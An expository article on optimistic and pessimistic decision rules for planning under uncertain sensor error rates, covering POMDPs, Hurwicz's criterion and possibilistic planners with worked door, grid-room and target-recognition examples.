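# Optimistic and Pessimistic Planning with Imprecise Observations

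## Choosing actions when sensor error rates are not known

Planning under uncertainty is the study of how an agent should choose actions when it does not know exactly what state the world is in. Most such agents have sensors that sometimes give wrong readings. To plan well, the agent needs an *observation model*, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. People often know this model only roughly. A technician may be confident that a sensor is right more often than not, but not know whether it errs one time in ten or four times in ten.

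An agent that knows its sensors' error rates only roughly can choose a plan by one of two simple rules. The optimistic rule picks the plan whose best plausible outcome is best, and the pessimistic rule picks the plan whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. Statisticians and economists worked out versions of both for single decisions around 1950. In the late 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers applied them to long sequences of decisions with noisy observations, using possibility theory, which ranks events as more or less plausible without assigning them probabilities. Most recent work uses sets of probabilities instead. Under either approach, the two rules can lead the same agent to opposite actions on the same sensor readings, such as going through a door or moving away from it. The difference matters most when a mistake is permanent.

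### States, observations and beliefs

The standard formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot that finds its way around an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn, and a T-junction sometimes looks to it like an L-junction. Their model has six parts:

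- a finite set S of states of the world
- a finite set A of actions
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking a in s
- a finite set Ω of observations
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. This is the observation model.

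The agent never sees s itself. It holds a *belief* b, a probability for each state, and after each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief and the action to predict the probability of each new state. The factor O then gives more weight to states in which the reading was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The resulting belief contains everything that past actions and readings reveal about the present state, so a *policy*, a rule for choosing the agent's actions, can take the belief as its only input.

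Planning from beliefs depends on having the right model. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that their planner seems to earn reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, because the agent computes it from correct observation and transition functions. If the observation function is wrong, the belief may no longer give the true probabilities, and the agent can be confident that it is in the wrong state even if it calculates correctly.

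### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors. One hides a goal worth +10, the other a pit worth −100, and the goal is equally likely to be behind either. The agent may enter a door or retreat, which is worth 0. A sensor indicates which door hides the goal. It is right with probability q, whichever door that is, and its errors are independent across readings. The example resembles the "tiger problem" of Kaelbling and colleagues, which has the same two rewards but subtracts 1 from the agent's total for each reading and resets the doors after each entry.

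If the agent has already taken some readings and must now enter or retreat, entering is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), where p is the probability that the favoured door hides the goal. This is positive when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed 10. Each reading for the door multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), and each reading against it divides them by the same factor. So for a known q, the odds depend only on the lead d, the number of readings for the door minus the number against, and equal (q/(1 − q))ᵈ.

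With an accuracy of 0.9, the factor is 9. One reading brings the odds to 9, just short of what the agent needs, and a second brings them to 81. With an accuracy of 0.6, the factor is only 1.5. A lead of five readings gives odds of 7.6, so the agent has to wait for a lead of six, which gives 11.4. The tiger problem is much the same, except that the agent weighs the penalty for listening longer. The best policy there is to open a door on a lead of two when each reading is right with probability 0.85, and on a lead of five when the probability is 0.65.

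Suppose the agent assumes a sensor accuracy of 0.9 when the truth is 0.6. It enters on a lead of two and expects to gain about 8.7. The true odds are 2.25, so the probability of the goal is about 0.69 and entering is worth about −24. An agent that makes the opposite mistake loses less. If it assumes 0.6 when the truth is 0.9, it turns down a bet worth 8.7 at a lead of two and bets worth slightly more at leads of three, four and five, but it never forgoes more than 10. Caution looks wise here mainly because the loss from the pit is much larger than the gain from the goal, rather than because of the logic of the rules. With +100 for the goal and −10 for the pit, the agent would enter on an even chance and the sensor would hardly matter.

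### Ways to state a rough error rate

Saghafian (2015), in *Ambiguous Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the usual reasons why an observation model is imprecise: someone has to estimate it, there is too little data, and experts disagree. He distinguishes *risk*, the spread of outcomes under a known model, from *ambiguity*, ignorance of the model. The agent at the doors would face risk even if it knew that q was exactly 0.9. It also faces ambiguity because it knows only that q is between 0.6 and 0.9.

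The simplest way to represent the unknown accuracy is as an interval, here from 0.6 to 0.9. A set of candidate models is more general. For example, if a workshop fitted either a good sensor with accuracy 0.9 or a cheap one with accuracy 0.6, and nobody recorded which, the set contains only those two models. Wald (1950) used this kind of set in *Statistical Decision Functions*, where he assumed only that the true distribution of the data belonged to a given class. Planners now call the class an *uncertainty set*.

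An interval doesn't specify whether the accuracy is one fixed but unknown number or can change within the interval from reading to reading, and the difference can matter a good deal. Suppose an agent that prepares for the worst has one reading against its door. If the accuracy is fixed, seven readings in favour are enough, because they restore the lead of six. If the accuracy can change, the worst case is that the favourable readings came at accuracy 0.6 and the contrary one at 0.9. The contrary reading then divides the odds by 9 while each favourable one multiplies them by only 1.5, so the agent needs twelve favourable readings. If the accuracy is fixed, the agent can also learn about it from the readings. Eleven readings one way and nine the other give a lead of two, but so much disagreement suggests that the accuracy is nearer 0.6 than 0.9.

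*Possibility degrees* require less than either. They are levels on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully plausible), and only their order has meaning. They need not add up to 1, and several states can have degree 1 at once. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2018), in *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes*, describe the two extremes. Under complete knowledge, one state has degree 1 and every other has 0. Under total ignorance, every state has degree 1. An even prior probability is a stronger statement than total ignorance, since it commits the agent to accept bets at better than even odds. For the sensor at the doors, the designer would give a correct reading degree 1 and a wrong one some degree λ below 1.

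Deciding where λ should come from is harder. Ben Amor and colleagues point out that simulation can estimate probabilities, while possibility degrees for the effects of actions usually have to come from experts, who can be asked to compare simple gambles. Asking experts suits a case with no data. A designer who reduces a thousand logged sensor readings to a single rank throws away most of the information.

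### Best case, worst case and mixtures

An agent may know the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. The *maximin* rule ranks actions by their worst possible outcome, and the *maximax* rule ranks them by their best. Entering a door may bring 10 or −100 and retreating brings 0, so a maximin agent retreats and a maximax agent enters. Sensor readings don't change either agent's choice, because no reading ever rules out the pit.

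Maximin is usually named after Wald, but he wrote in terms of expected losses, so his rule is *minimax*: choose the procedure whose greatest expected loss, over all distributions in the class, is smallest. He thought this generally reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. He also showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax procedure is the best procedure for the least favourable prior.

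Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, put forward a rule between the extremes in February 1951, in a three-page note for the Cowles Commission. The agent fixes a weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each action the score

α · (best outcome) + (1 − α) · (worst outcome).

Hurwicz's criterion is maximax when α = 1 and maximin when α = 0. Some authors, including Saghafian, put α on the worst outcome instead. In the door example, entering scores 10α − 100(1 − α), which is above 0 when α exceeds 10/11. This is the same threshold as odds of 10 because, with only two outcomes, α enters the calculation in the same way as the probability of the better one. Unlike a probability, α expresses an attitude and does not change when readings arrive.

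Why look only at the extremes? *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of an argument that Hurwicz made later in 1951. It takes four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- The preferences are reflexive and transitive.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- It makes no difference which state has which payoff, so the agent may shuffle the payoffs among the states.
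- If two options each give one payoff across a pair of states, merging that pair into a single state does not change how the options compare.

Together these conditions imply that the agent is indifferent between any two options with the same best and worst payoffs. With three states, an option can be written as a triple of payoffs, where m is the worst payoff and M the best. Each of (m, m, M) and (M, M, m) has the same payoff in the first two states, so the agent may merge those states and compare (m, M) with (M, m). These differ only in the order of the states, so they are equally good, and so are the two triples. Reordering the states also turns (M, M, m) into (m, M, M), so (m, m, M) and (m, M, M) are equally good. Any option (m, x, M) lies between those two, so the value of x makes no difference.

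Each condition looks harmless, but together they have a severe result. An option that yields 10 in ninety-nine states and −100 in one ranks equal to an option that yields −100 in ninety-nine states and 10 in one. Slightly strengthening the second condition makes the conditions inconsistent. If the agent must strictly prefer an option that is never worse and somewhere better, it must prefer (m, M, M) to (m, m, M), which the other conditions rank as equal. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* reports that Johan Gustafsson arrived at much the same point and presents it as an impossibility result. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, the online edition of a much older text, present their polished version as a description of complete ignorance. That seems right, because the shuffling condition is plausible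 only for someone with no reason at all to think one state likelier than another, and an agent with even a poor sensor has such a reason.

An agent with an uncertainty set can compute the *expected* value of each action under every model in the set, then take the worst or the best of those values. Gilboa and Schmeidler provided the foundation for the pessimistic version, called maximin expected utility. They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy a short list of conditions exactly when it ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability measures. The distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that an agent indifferent between two actions finds hedging with a mixture of them at least as good as choosing either.

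In the door example, when an agent has a positive lead, the worst-case sensor accuracy is always 0.6 and the best case is always 0.9. The pessimistic agent therefore behaves like a Bayesian who assumes the accuracy is 0.6, and the optimistic agent behaves like one who assumes it is 0.9. A Hurwicz-style mixture falls between them.

| Lead | Value of entering at accuracy 0.6 | Value of entering at accuracy 0.9 | The agent enters if α is above |
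|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −34.0 | −1.0 | (never enters) |
| 2 | −23.8 | 8.7 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −15.1 | 9.8 | 0.61 |
| 4 | −8.1 | 10.0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 10.0 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 10.0 | (always enters) |

Both agents are far more moderate than the ones that had no probabilities. The optimist does not enter after a single reading, and the pessimist eventually enters. They disagree only at leads of two to five. Optimism about a sensor's accuracy is much milder than optimism about what is behind a door, and arguments against the latter do not necessarily apply to the former.

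Saghafian objects that the pure worst-case rule typically makes decisions too conservative, so he builds his planner on the mixture. He also tested it on a medical decision that physicians at the Mayo Clinic face. He cites evidence that people are not pure pessimists: entrepreneurs in one survey showed very little aversion to ambiguity, and people who feel competent in a subject often welcome it. Findings about how people choose don't settle how a machine should. His objection to conservatism is stronger, and the table gives a rough idea of how much an agent can lose by being too cautious. If the accuracy is really 0.9, an agent that waits for a lead of six instead of two needs at least four more readings, and if it has to decide before they arrive, it gives up an expected gain of nearly 9.

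### The same doors with possibility degrees

The possibilistic criteria keep the idea of best and worst outcomes, and let implausible outcomes count for less. Let π(s) be the possibility degree of outcome s and μ(s) its *preference degree*, a level on the same scale that expresses how satisfactory it is. Then an action has

- optimistic value: max over s of min(π(s), μ(s))
- pessimistic value: min over s of max(1 − π(s), μ(s)).

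The optimistic value is high if at least one outcome is both plausible and good, while the pessimistic value is high only if every outcome is either good or implausible. On a purely ordinal scale, "1 − π" means reversing the scale, which requires no subtraction.

Ben Amor and colleagues credit the pessimistic criterion to Thomas Whalen and the optimistic one to Ronald Yager. Whalen (1984), in *Decisionmaking under uncertainty with various assumptions about available information*, surveyed six methods for choosing among actions, which differ mainly in how much information they assume. Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, then gave the pessimistic criterion axioms modelled on those for expected utility. They also showed that it becomes the older Wald criterion under total ignorance, and that under partial ignorance it takes into account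 that some situations are more plausible than others. *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* derives both criteria from conditions on how a person ranks acts, following the approach of Leonard Savage's classic defence of expected utility.

In the door example, the goal has preference 1, the pit 0 and retreat 0.5. Before any reading, both arrangements of the doors have possibility degree 1. Entering therefore has optimistic value max(min(1, 1), min(1, 0)) = 1 and pessimistic value min(max(0, 1), max(0, 0)) = 0. Retreat has value 0.5 under both criteria, so entering without a reading is better under the optimistic criterion and retreating is better under the pessimistic one.

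A reading now points to the left door. Sabbadin (2013), a paper that dates from 1999, gives the possibilistic version of Bayes' rule, which uses the minimum instead of multiplication. The joint degree of a state and a reading is the smaller of the state's old degree and the reading's degree in that state. The states with the highest joint degree are then raised to 1, and the others keep their joint degree. So "goal on the left" has min(1, 1) = 1 and "goal on the right" has min(1, λ) = λ. Entering the left door still has optimistic value 1, but its pessimistic value has risen from 0 to 1 − λ, so the pessimist enters if λ is below 0.5.

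A second reading that also points left changes nothing, because the joint degree of "goal on the right" is min(λ, λ) = λ, and it stays at λ after a hundred more such readings. Even then, a single reading to the right brings both states to joint degree λ. Both then rise to 1, which returns the agent to total ignorance. The probabilistic agent in effect keeps a count that can rise or fall without limit, while the possibilistic agent has only three belief states: left, right and undecided. Only a sensor with a smaller λ can lower the degree of error.

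Sabbadin counts the small number of possible beliefs as an advantage, and it does make computation easier. A POMDP with probabilities has infinitely many beliefs even with only two states, whereas a possibilistic POMDP on a finite scale has finitely many, so an ordinary algorithm for fully observed problems can solve it. But the possibilistic agent loses the evidence from repeated readings, and whether that matters depends on why the sensor errs. If the cause is lasting, such as dirt on a lens, a second look through the same lens adds very little, and the agent is right to ignore it. If the errors are independent, as the example assumes, the agent ignores good evidence. With λ at 0.5 or above, the pessimist never enters, however many readings agree, while a Bayesian who assumes the lowest accuracy in the range would enter at a lead of six. A variant of the rule multiplies degrees instead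 of taking the minimum, so a lead of d leaves the wrong state with degree λᵈ, and setting λ = (1 − q)/q reproduces the Bayesian odds. Multiplication needs real numbers, though, so this variant doesn't work on a scale that only ranks degrees.

Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, first presented in 1998, explain that both possibilistic criteria are medians, whereas expected utility is an average. For an action with one good and one bad outcome, the value is the middle one of three levels: how good the good outcome is, how bad the bad one is, and how confident the agent is of the good one. In their example, a driver picks a route to a meeting. If she is confident enough that there will be no traffic jam, she values the route as if the delay were certain to be small. If she has some doubt, the value equals her degree of confidence, and if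 she has no confidence at all, she values the route as if she were already in the jam. They say the framework is meant for decisions that a person makes once. An average makes most sense for someone who, unlike a person at the edge of a pit, will face the same choice many times and can set gains against losses.

A weakness of the method is that it measures plausibility and satisfaction on the same scale. It compares 1 − λ with the preference degree of retreat, and the value of 0.5 for retreat was simply a choice. Suppose the designer instead sets the degree in proportion to the payoffs. Zero lies 100/110 of the way from −100 to 10, so retreat has degree 10/11, and the pessimist enters only if λ is below 1/11. Vejnarová (2015), in *On decision-making in possibility theory*, uses a link between possibility and probability that leads to the same figure. One can read a possibility distribution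 as the upper bound of a set of probability distributions and apply the minimax principle to that set. After one reading, the probability of the pit can then be anything up to λ, so the lowest expected value of entering is 10 − 110λ, which is positive when λ is below 1/11. With retreat at 0.5, the possibilistic pessimist enters even when the possibility of a pit is 0.49, so whether it deserves to be called cautious depends on where the designer places retreat on the scale.

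### Traps

The agent cannot leave the pit, whereas in the tiger problem it receives a penalty, the doors reset, and it continues. The numbers don't show this difference. A *trap* is an unsatisfactory state, or set of states, that the agent cannot leave. Whatever it does there, the probability (or the possibility degree) of reaching any state outside is zero. The goal is not a trap, even if the agent cannot leave it, because it is satisfactory.

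An agent can also get stuck without being in a trap. With λ at 0.5, the possibilistic pessimist's own decision rule makes it turn away from the doors on every visit, even though it could still choose either one and all the readings agree. The optimist typically fails by entering a trap it mistook for a goal, while the pessimist stops short of the goal because it won't take the risk.

Sabbadin regarded the first as the greater danger. He chose the pessimistic criterion for his planner because its best policies come with "some guarantee" of eventually reaching a state that is not totally unsatisfactory, and he had no similar guarantee for the optimistic ones. In the door example, entering before any reading has pessimistic value 0 and optimistic value 1, so even an optimistic value of 1 does not rule out a fully plausible pit. A pessimistic value above 0 means that the pit is less than fully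 plausible, though it may still be possible. If an agent enters at pessimistic value 1 − λ, the pit is still possible to degree λ.

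## A cautious robot that locates itself by the walls around it

The agent at the doors made only one decision, but a robot crossing a room makes several, and each move changes both its position and the information it has. Sabbadin handled such problems by treating the agent's belief as the state, as probabilistic planners also do.

### Updating a belief with minimum and maximum

Suppose the robot holds belief β, where β(s) is the possibility degree of state s, and takes action a. It first works out how possible each next state s′ is:

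βₐ(s′) = max over s of min(π(s′ | s, a), β(s))

Here π(s′ | s, a) is the possibility of moving from s to s′. A route to s′ is only as possible as the weaker of two things, having been in s and making that move, and s′ is as possible as the best route to it. The same reasoning gives the possibility of each observation o:

βₐ(o) = max over s′ of min(π(o | s′, a), βₐ(s′))

After observing o, the robot revises its belief to βₐₒ:

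- βₐₒ(s′) = 1 if min(π(o | s′, a), βₐ(s′)) equals βₐ(o) and is above 0
- βₐₒ(s′) = min(π(o | s′, a), βₐ(s′)) otherwise.

This is the rule from the two-door example, with a step added first to account for the robot's move. *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs* (Drougard, Farges and colleagues, 2013) gives the last step in this form. Sabbadin's own formula mistakenly keeps the old degree of a state that fits the observation poorly but is not ruled out by it. This contradicts the definition of conditioning he gives a little earlier. In the two-door example, it would make the sensor useless, because "goal on the right" would stay at 1 after a reading to the left.

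### Valuing a belief by its worst case

The robot applies the pessimistic criterion to its belief:

μ(β) = min over s of max(1 − β(s), μ(s))

For a plan with several steps, let u′ be the value of a belief with one step fewer to go. The pessimistic equation is then

u(β) = max over a of min( μ(β), min over o of max(1 − βₐ(o), u′(βₐₒ)) ).

For each observation that could follow an action, the robot takes the value of the belief it would then hold or 1 minus the observation's possibility, whichever is larger. It assumes it will get the observation with the lowest result, and picks the action for which that result is highest.

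With the term μ(β), a run is only as good as its worst state. Sabbadin, Fargier and Lang (1998), in *Towards qualitative approaches to multi-stage decision making*, had set up the same rule for an agent that always sees its state. Drougard, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues (2015), in *Processus décisionnels de Markov possibilistes à observabilité mixte*, object that the rule ties two runs with the same worst state even if one is better at every other step. The rule is plainly wrong for a robot that has to cross a room to reach a goal, because a run that starts in an unsatisfactory square would be worth 0 however it ended. Sabbadin therefore drops μ(β) from the equation when only the robot's final position matters, and his example uses that shorter version.

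The algorithm is a form of value iteration. It starts with u(β) = μ(β) and applies the equation to every belief again and again until nothing changes. Sabbadin assumes that the robot has a stay action, which certainly leaves it where it is, so another round can never lower a value. Values can only climb, and the scale has finitely many levels, so the process has to stop. (That the policy it returns is the best one needs a separate proof.)

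Sabbadin remarks that the starting values cannot be arbitrary, whereas they can be in ordinary value iteration with discounted rewards. If every belief started with the value 1, the shorter equation would already hold for all of them, and the algorithm would stop at once and assign complete satisfaction to every belief. When the algorithm starts from μ, a belief gets a high value only if some plan leads from it to a good state.

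### Finitely many beliefs, but a great many

The number of beliefs stays finite because minimum, maximum and reversal of the scale only ever return levels that are already on it. For a finite scale L and a finite set of states S, Sabbadin gives |L| to the power |S| as an upper limit. Drougard and colleagues give the exact count, which leaves out the assignments in which no state has degree 1:

|L|^|S| − (|L| − 1)^|S|

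Sabbadin's room has seven free squares, and its degrees fit on a five-level scale (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), which gives 78,125 − 16,384 = 61,741 beliefs. A room with twenty free squares would have about 94 trillion. The worst-case running time grows even faster, in proportion to |L| to the power 2|S| + 1. Drougard and colleagues conclude that the size of the belief space makes possibilistic POMDPs unusable in practice unless the problem has structure to exploit. Sabbadin's answer was that a robot may be able to reach only a small part of the space from where it starts, as in his example.

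### The room

The room is a grid of three squares by three, with two squares blocked. The numbers in brackets are preference degrees.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A (0) | blocked | B (0) |
| Centre | C (0) | D (0) | E (0.5) |
| Bottom | blocked | F (0.5) | G, the goal (1) |

The robot can stay, or move up, down, left or right. If it moves towards a free square, it reaches that square with possibility 1, but it may also slip into another neighbouring square, with possibility 0.2 in this example. After each action it sees which sides of its square have walls, and a blocked neighbour looks like a wall. It begins without having seen anything, so all seven squares have degree 1.

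The robot always sees the walls around it correctly, but two pairs of squares look alike. A and B both have walls above, left and right. C and F both have walls to the left and below. The robot can identify each of the other three squares by its walls.

Sabbadin lists eight beliefs that the robot can reach: anywhere, "A or B", "C or F", and certainty of being in C, D, E, F or G. The list is not quite complete. A robot that knows it is in E and moves up can end up certain of being in B, for instance. The missing beliefs make no difference to the results below. These are the values after each round, computed from the equation:

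| Belief | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stay |
| E | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | down |
| F | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | right |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | down |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | right |
| C or F | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | right |
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | down |
| Anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | down |

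In round 1, moving down from E should bring the robot to G, which has value 1. A slip has possibility 0.2, so it counts as max(1 − 0.2, value of the square it lands in), which is 0.8 even if that square has value 0. E gets the lower of the two values, 0.8. Moving right from F works the same way. Moving down from D should lead to F, which is still worth 0.5 at this point, so D gets 0.5.

In round 2, F is worth 0.8 and D rises to the same value. A robot that believes it is in C or F doesn't need to find out which before it moves, because moving right is correct from both. This takes it to D, worth 0.5 after the first round, or to G, worth 1, and the worse of the two determines the value.

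Round 3 raises the value of "C or F" to 0.8 and, for the first time, gives a positive value to the robot that has no idea where it is. If that robot moves down, it will certainly not end up in the top row. It may see the walls shared by C and F, those of E, or those of G, each with possibility 1, or the single wall of D with possibility 0.2. The worst of these outcomes is "C or F", which was worth 0.5 after round 2, so the robot's value in round 3 is 0.5. In round 4 the same calculation uses the new value of "C or F" and gives 0.8. Sabbadin prints 0.5 for round 4, but the fifth round changes nothing, and he then gives the policy a value of 0.8 from every start except G, which agrees with the recomputed figure.

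The robot has to use the action that last raised the value, which is the one shown in the table, because the final values alone don't determine the policy. Once E is worth 0.8, staying there scores 0.8, the same as moving down.

The guaranteed value of 0.8 means that every possible ending either has preference at least 0.8, which only the goal has, or has possibility at most 0.2. The robot ends at the goal unless it slips. Without slips, it would get there in at most four moves. If it starts in A, for example, it moves down to C, believes that it is in C or F, and moves right. The single wall above it now shows that it is in D, so it goes down to F and then right to G.

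A robot that always knew its square would have the same guarantee of 0.8, also after four rounds. Seeing only walls doesn't lower the guarantee, and seeing nothing wouldn't either, because the fixed sequence down, right, down, right leads from all seven squares to G if bumping into a wall leaves the robot in place. The example illustrates the calculation clearly but doesn't show that the method copes with a poor sensor. The wall sensor never errs, and if it did, the robot could ignore it and keep the same guarantee.

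### What an optimist would see in the same room

Drougard and colleagues give the optimistic counterpart of the equation:

u(β) = max over a of max over o of min(βₐ(o), u′(βₐₒ))

The robot now assumes the best sufficiently plausible observation after each action. Its starting values are still the pessimistic μ(β), which Drougard and colleagues chose so that the robot would prefer informative beliefs. Otherwise, a robot with no idea where it is would have value 1 before it moved, because it might already be in G.

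Even so, that robot reaches value 1 after a single round, because if it moves down, it may see the walls of G, and that observation has possibility 1. After three rounds all eight beliefs are worth 1, so the value no longer distinguishes standing next to the goal from being lost. It also no longer reflects the slips, and would be the same if they were fully possible instead of having degree 0.2.

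That does no harm in this room, where the robot can always try again. But suppose the floor between E and G has a hole that the robot cannot climb out of, and that moving down from E may lead to G or into the hole, each with possibility 1. The robot still starts without knowing where it is. The optimistic value of moving down immediately is still 1, but the pessimistic value is 0 because the robot may be in E. If the robot instead stays where it is for one step and looks at the walls, the pessimistic value is 0.8, because it can go around through D and F if it finds that it is in E. The optimistic value of staying is also 1, so an optimistic planner has no reason to look first.

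This difference underlies the guarantee for which Sabbadin preferred pessimism. The optimistic value shows only that a good run is plausible. Sabbadin and colleagues had pointed out the year before that the pessimistic index takes account of all cases and concentrates on the worst, while the optimistic index takes account of only the best state. They thought it unreasonable to maximise the optimistic index alone. If every move is either possible or impossible, with nothing in between, an agent that does so "takes its desires for reality", because it assumes at each step that the best possible outcome will occur.

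However, the guarantee holds only if some policy has a pessimistic value above 0. Often none does, and then the pessimist has no preference among its options, even when some are much more likely to work than others. Sabbadin and colleagues acknowledged this and used the optimistic value to break ties. In one of their examples, two policies have pessimistic value 0.6, and the agent chooses the one with optimistic value 0.7 over the one with optimistic value 0.6. This seems sensible, though it wouldn't help in the wall-sensing room, where the optimistic values are all tied as well.

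Sabbadin chose the pessimistic criterion because of the danger that the robot could get trapped. That cannot happen in his example, because the robot can leave all of the least satisfactory squares. Drougard and colleagues use the optimistic criterion for problems in which the agent runs no risk of being blocked in an unsatisfactory state, so by their standard the optimistic criterion would suit Sabbadin's example.

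### Nature picks the observation

In his conclusion, Sabbadin suggests that the pessimistic equation can also be read as a game between the robot and nature, an imagined opponent who chooses the worst possible observation after each action. The "max over a" is the robot's turn and the "min over o" is nature's.

After the robot's first move down, nature can show it the walls of C and F, those of E, or those of G. In round 3 these observations are worth 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so nature, as the robot's opponent, chooses the walls of C and F. Nature could also show the single wall of D, but that observation has possibility 0.2, so the equation doesn't let it lower the value below 0.8. The equation limits the harm nature can do with an implausible choice, but not with a fully plausible one.

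A run is as possible as its least possible step, so a run with one slip and a run with fifty slips both have degree 0.2. After the first slip, nature can make the robot slip at every later step without making the run less possible. This is why the value of E stays at 0.8 when the robot has unlimited time to try again. If slips were independent and had a fixed probability below 1, the chance that a persistent robot never reached the goal would shrink towards zero.

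The effect is more serious when slips are more plausible. If their degree rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a slip on the way from E to G counts as max(0.4, value of the square it lands in). No square except G is worth more than 0.5 at the start, so moving down from E scores at most 0.5. E is already worth that much, and further rounds never raise its value. The same holds for F. The pessimistic robot goes to E or F and then has no reason to go on, even though the goal is one step away and it could keep trying without risking permanent harm. A robot that planned with probabilities would keep trying, and so would the optimistic robot.

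As with repeated readings at the doors, the rule is reasonable if the slips have a lasting cause, such as a tilted floor, but far too pessimistic if they are independent. Later work on robust POMDPs defines the worst case differently. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs* (2024) chooses the worst-case probabilities from uncertainty sets. If those sets rule out guaranteed failure, the robot still succeeds some of the time, even in the worst case.

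## An optimistic robot that tells two targets apart

Drougard and colleagues tested an optimistic planner on a robot that, unlike the one in Sabbadin's room, sometimes misidentifies what it sees. Its designers know the error rates only roughly. The robot moves on a square grid with targets in two opposite corners, and it starts in a third corner, equally far from both. One target is A and the other is B. The robot has to find out which is A and reach it as soon as possible. It always knows its own position and the positions of the targets, and its moves never fail. After each move, it takes a picture of each target, and image-processing software labels each one A or B. Either label can be wrong, so both targets may be labeled A, or both B.

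Drougard and colleagues chose vision because they think vision software is too complex for anyone to calculate its error probabilities rigorously, whereas a rough ranking of its performance is easier to obtain. Some designers measure the errors instead. *POMDP-based online target detection and recognition for autonomous UAVs* describes a drone that must land in a zone containing a particular model of car. The drone's observation model comes from a statistical analysis of its image-processing software. But measured error rates hold only while the mission's images resemble those used in the analysis. Drougard and colleagues simulated a mission in which the assumed rates are badly wrong.

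### Separating the visible from the hidden

The state combines the robot's position, which the robot sees, with the arrangement of the targets, which it doesn't. A general possibilistic planner ignores this difference. On a 3 × 3 grid, it works with 9 × 2 = 18 states, which gives 5¹⁸ − 4¹⁸ beliefs on a five-level scale, or more than 3.7 trillion.

Almost all of these are beliefs that the robot can never hold. It observes its position after every move, so every state with a different position gets degree 0. Drougard and colleagues prove that if the robot knows its starting position, each belief it can reach consists of one position and one possibility distribution over the hidden part. They call the model *mixed-observable* and adapted it from work on probabilistic planners. If V is the set of positions and H the set of hidden arrangements, the number of beliefs is

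|V| × (|L|^|H| − (|L| − 1)^|H|).

For the small grid, this is 9 × (25 − 16) = 81. The distances on that grid actually give six levels instead of five, so the number of beliefs should be 99 with the separation and about 98 trillion without it. The experiment uses a ten-by-ten grid and a scale of 51 levels, which gives 10,100 beliefs. Without the separation, the number of beliefs would have 342 digits.

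The saving depends on how much the robot can see. It would not have helped in the wall-sensing room, where the robot's own position was hidden.

### A criterion with two halves

The planner uses the optimistic equation from the wall-sensing room, again with pessimistic starting values. The criterion is therefore a hybrid, optimistic about which readings will come but pessimistic about the state, given what the robot then believes. Suppose the robot is at target 1 and considers it fully possible that this is A, but also possible to degree x that it is B. The starting value is then 1 − x, whereas a fully optimistic rule would give 1 for any x. The hybrid rewards the robot for being sure, but assumes that the readings along the way will make it sure of the favourable answer.

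The pessimistic half of the criterion has no effect in this task. Drougard and colleagues assume that the software makes no errors when the robot is on a target's own square, so a robot standing on a target always knows which one it is. When a belief is certain, the pessimistic and optimistic starting values are the same. The planner therefore acted optimistically in the experiment, even though its criterion is partly pessimistic.

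### Nearer readings replace farther ones

The possibilistic model gives a correct label degree 1 everywhere. A wrong label for a target has a degree that grows with the distance to that target:

distance / (√2 · (g − 1)),

where g is the width of the grid. On the 10×10 grid, the degree is 0 on the target's own square, 0.08 one square away, 0.31 four squares away and 0.71 at the start, nine squares from each target.

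With two arrangements, one always has degree 1, so the other's degree x measures the robot's doubt. Applying the belief update from the wall-sensing room to the four possible pairs of labels gives a simple rule. Unless the robot is equally far from both targets, it goes by the label of the nearer one. Let e be the error degree of that label. Then:

- If the reading agrees with the robot's belief, the new doubt is the smaller of x and e.
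- If it disagrees and e is below x, the robot changes sides, and its new doubt is e.
- If it disagrees and e is above x, the belief stays the same.

Drougard and colleagues list these three cases but not the tie, in which the reading disagrees and e equals x. Both arrangements then rise to degree 1 and the robot returns to total ignorance, as it did at the two doors, where every reading had the same error degree. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that starts in total ignorance never becomes less informed. One version of this result requires that the hidden state never changes and that no two hidden states share an error degree below 1. The target task does not meet the second requirement, because the error degree at a given distance is the same whichever target is A.

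Unless there is a tie, the robot's belief depends on the reading it took when it was closest to a target. Even a hundred readings from farther away can't outweigh it. The designer needs to know only that vision gets worse with distance, not by how much.

### The experiment

For comparison, Drougard and colleagues ran APPL, a planner that uses probabilities and also takes advantage of mixed observability. They gave it this estimate of the probability of a correct label:

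½ · [1 + exp(−distance/10)].

This value is 1 on the target's square, about 0.95 one square away, 0.84 at four squares and 0.70 at nine. The robot lost 1 point for each step, gained 100 for reaching A and lost 100 for choosing B. APPL finds approximately optimal policies, but trying to compute a closer approximation used up the computer's memory. An exact algorithm for the same problem ran out of memory after 15 rounds.

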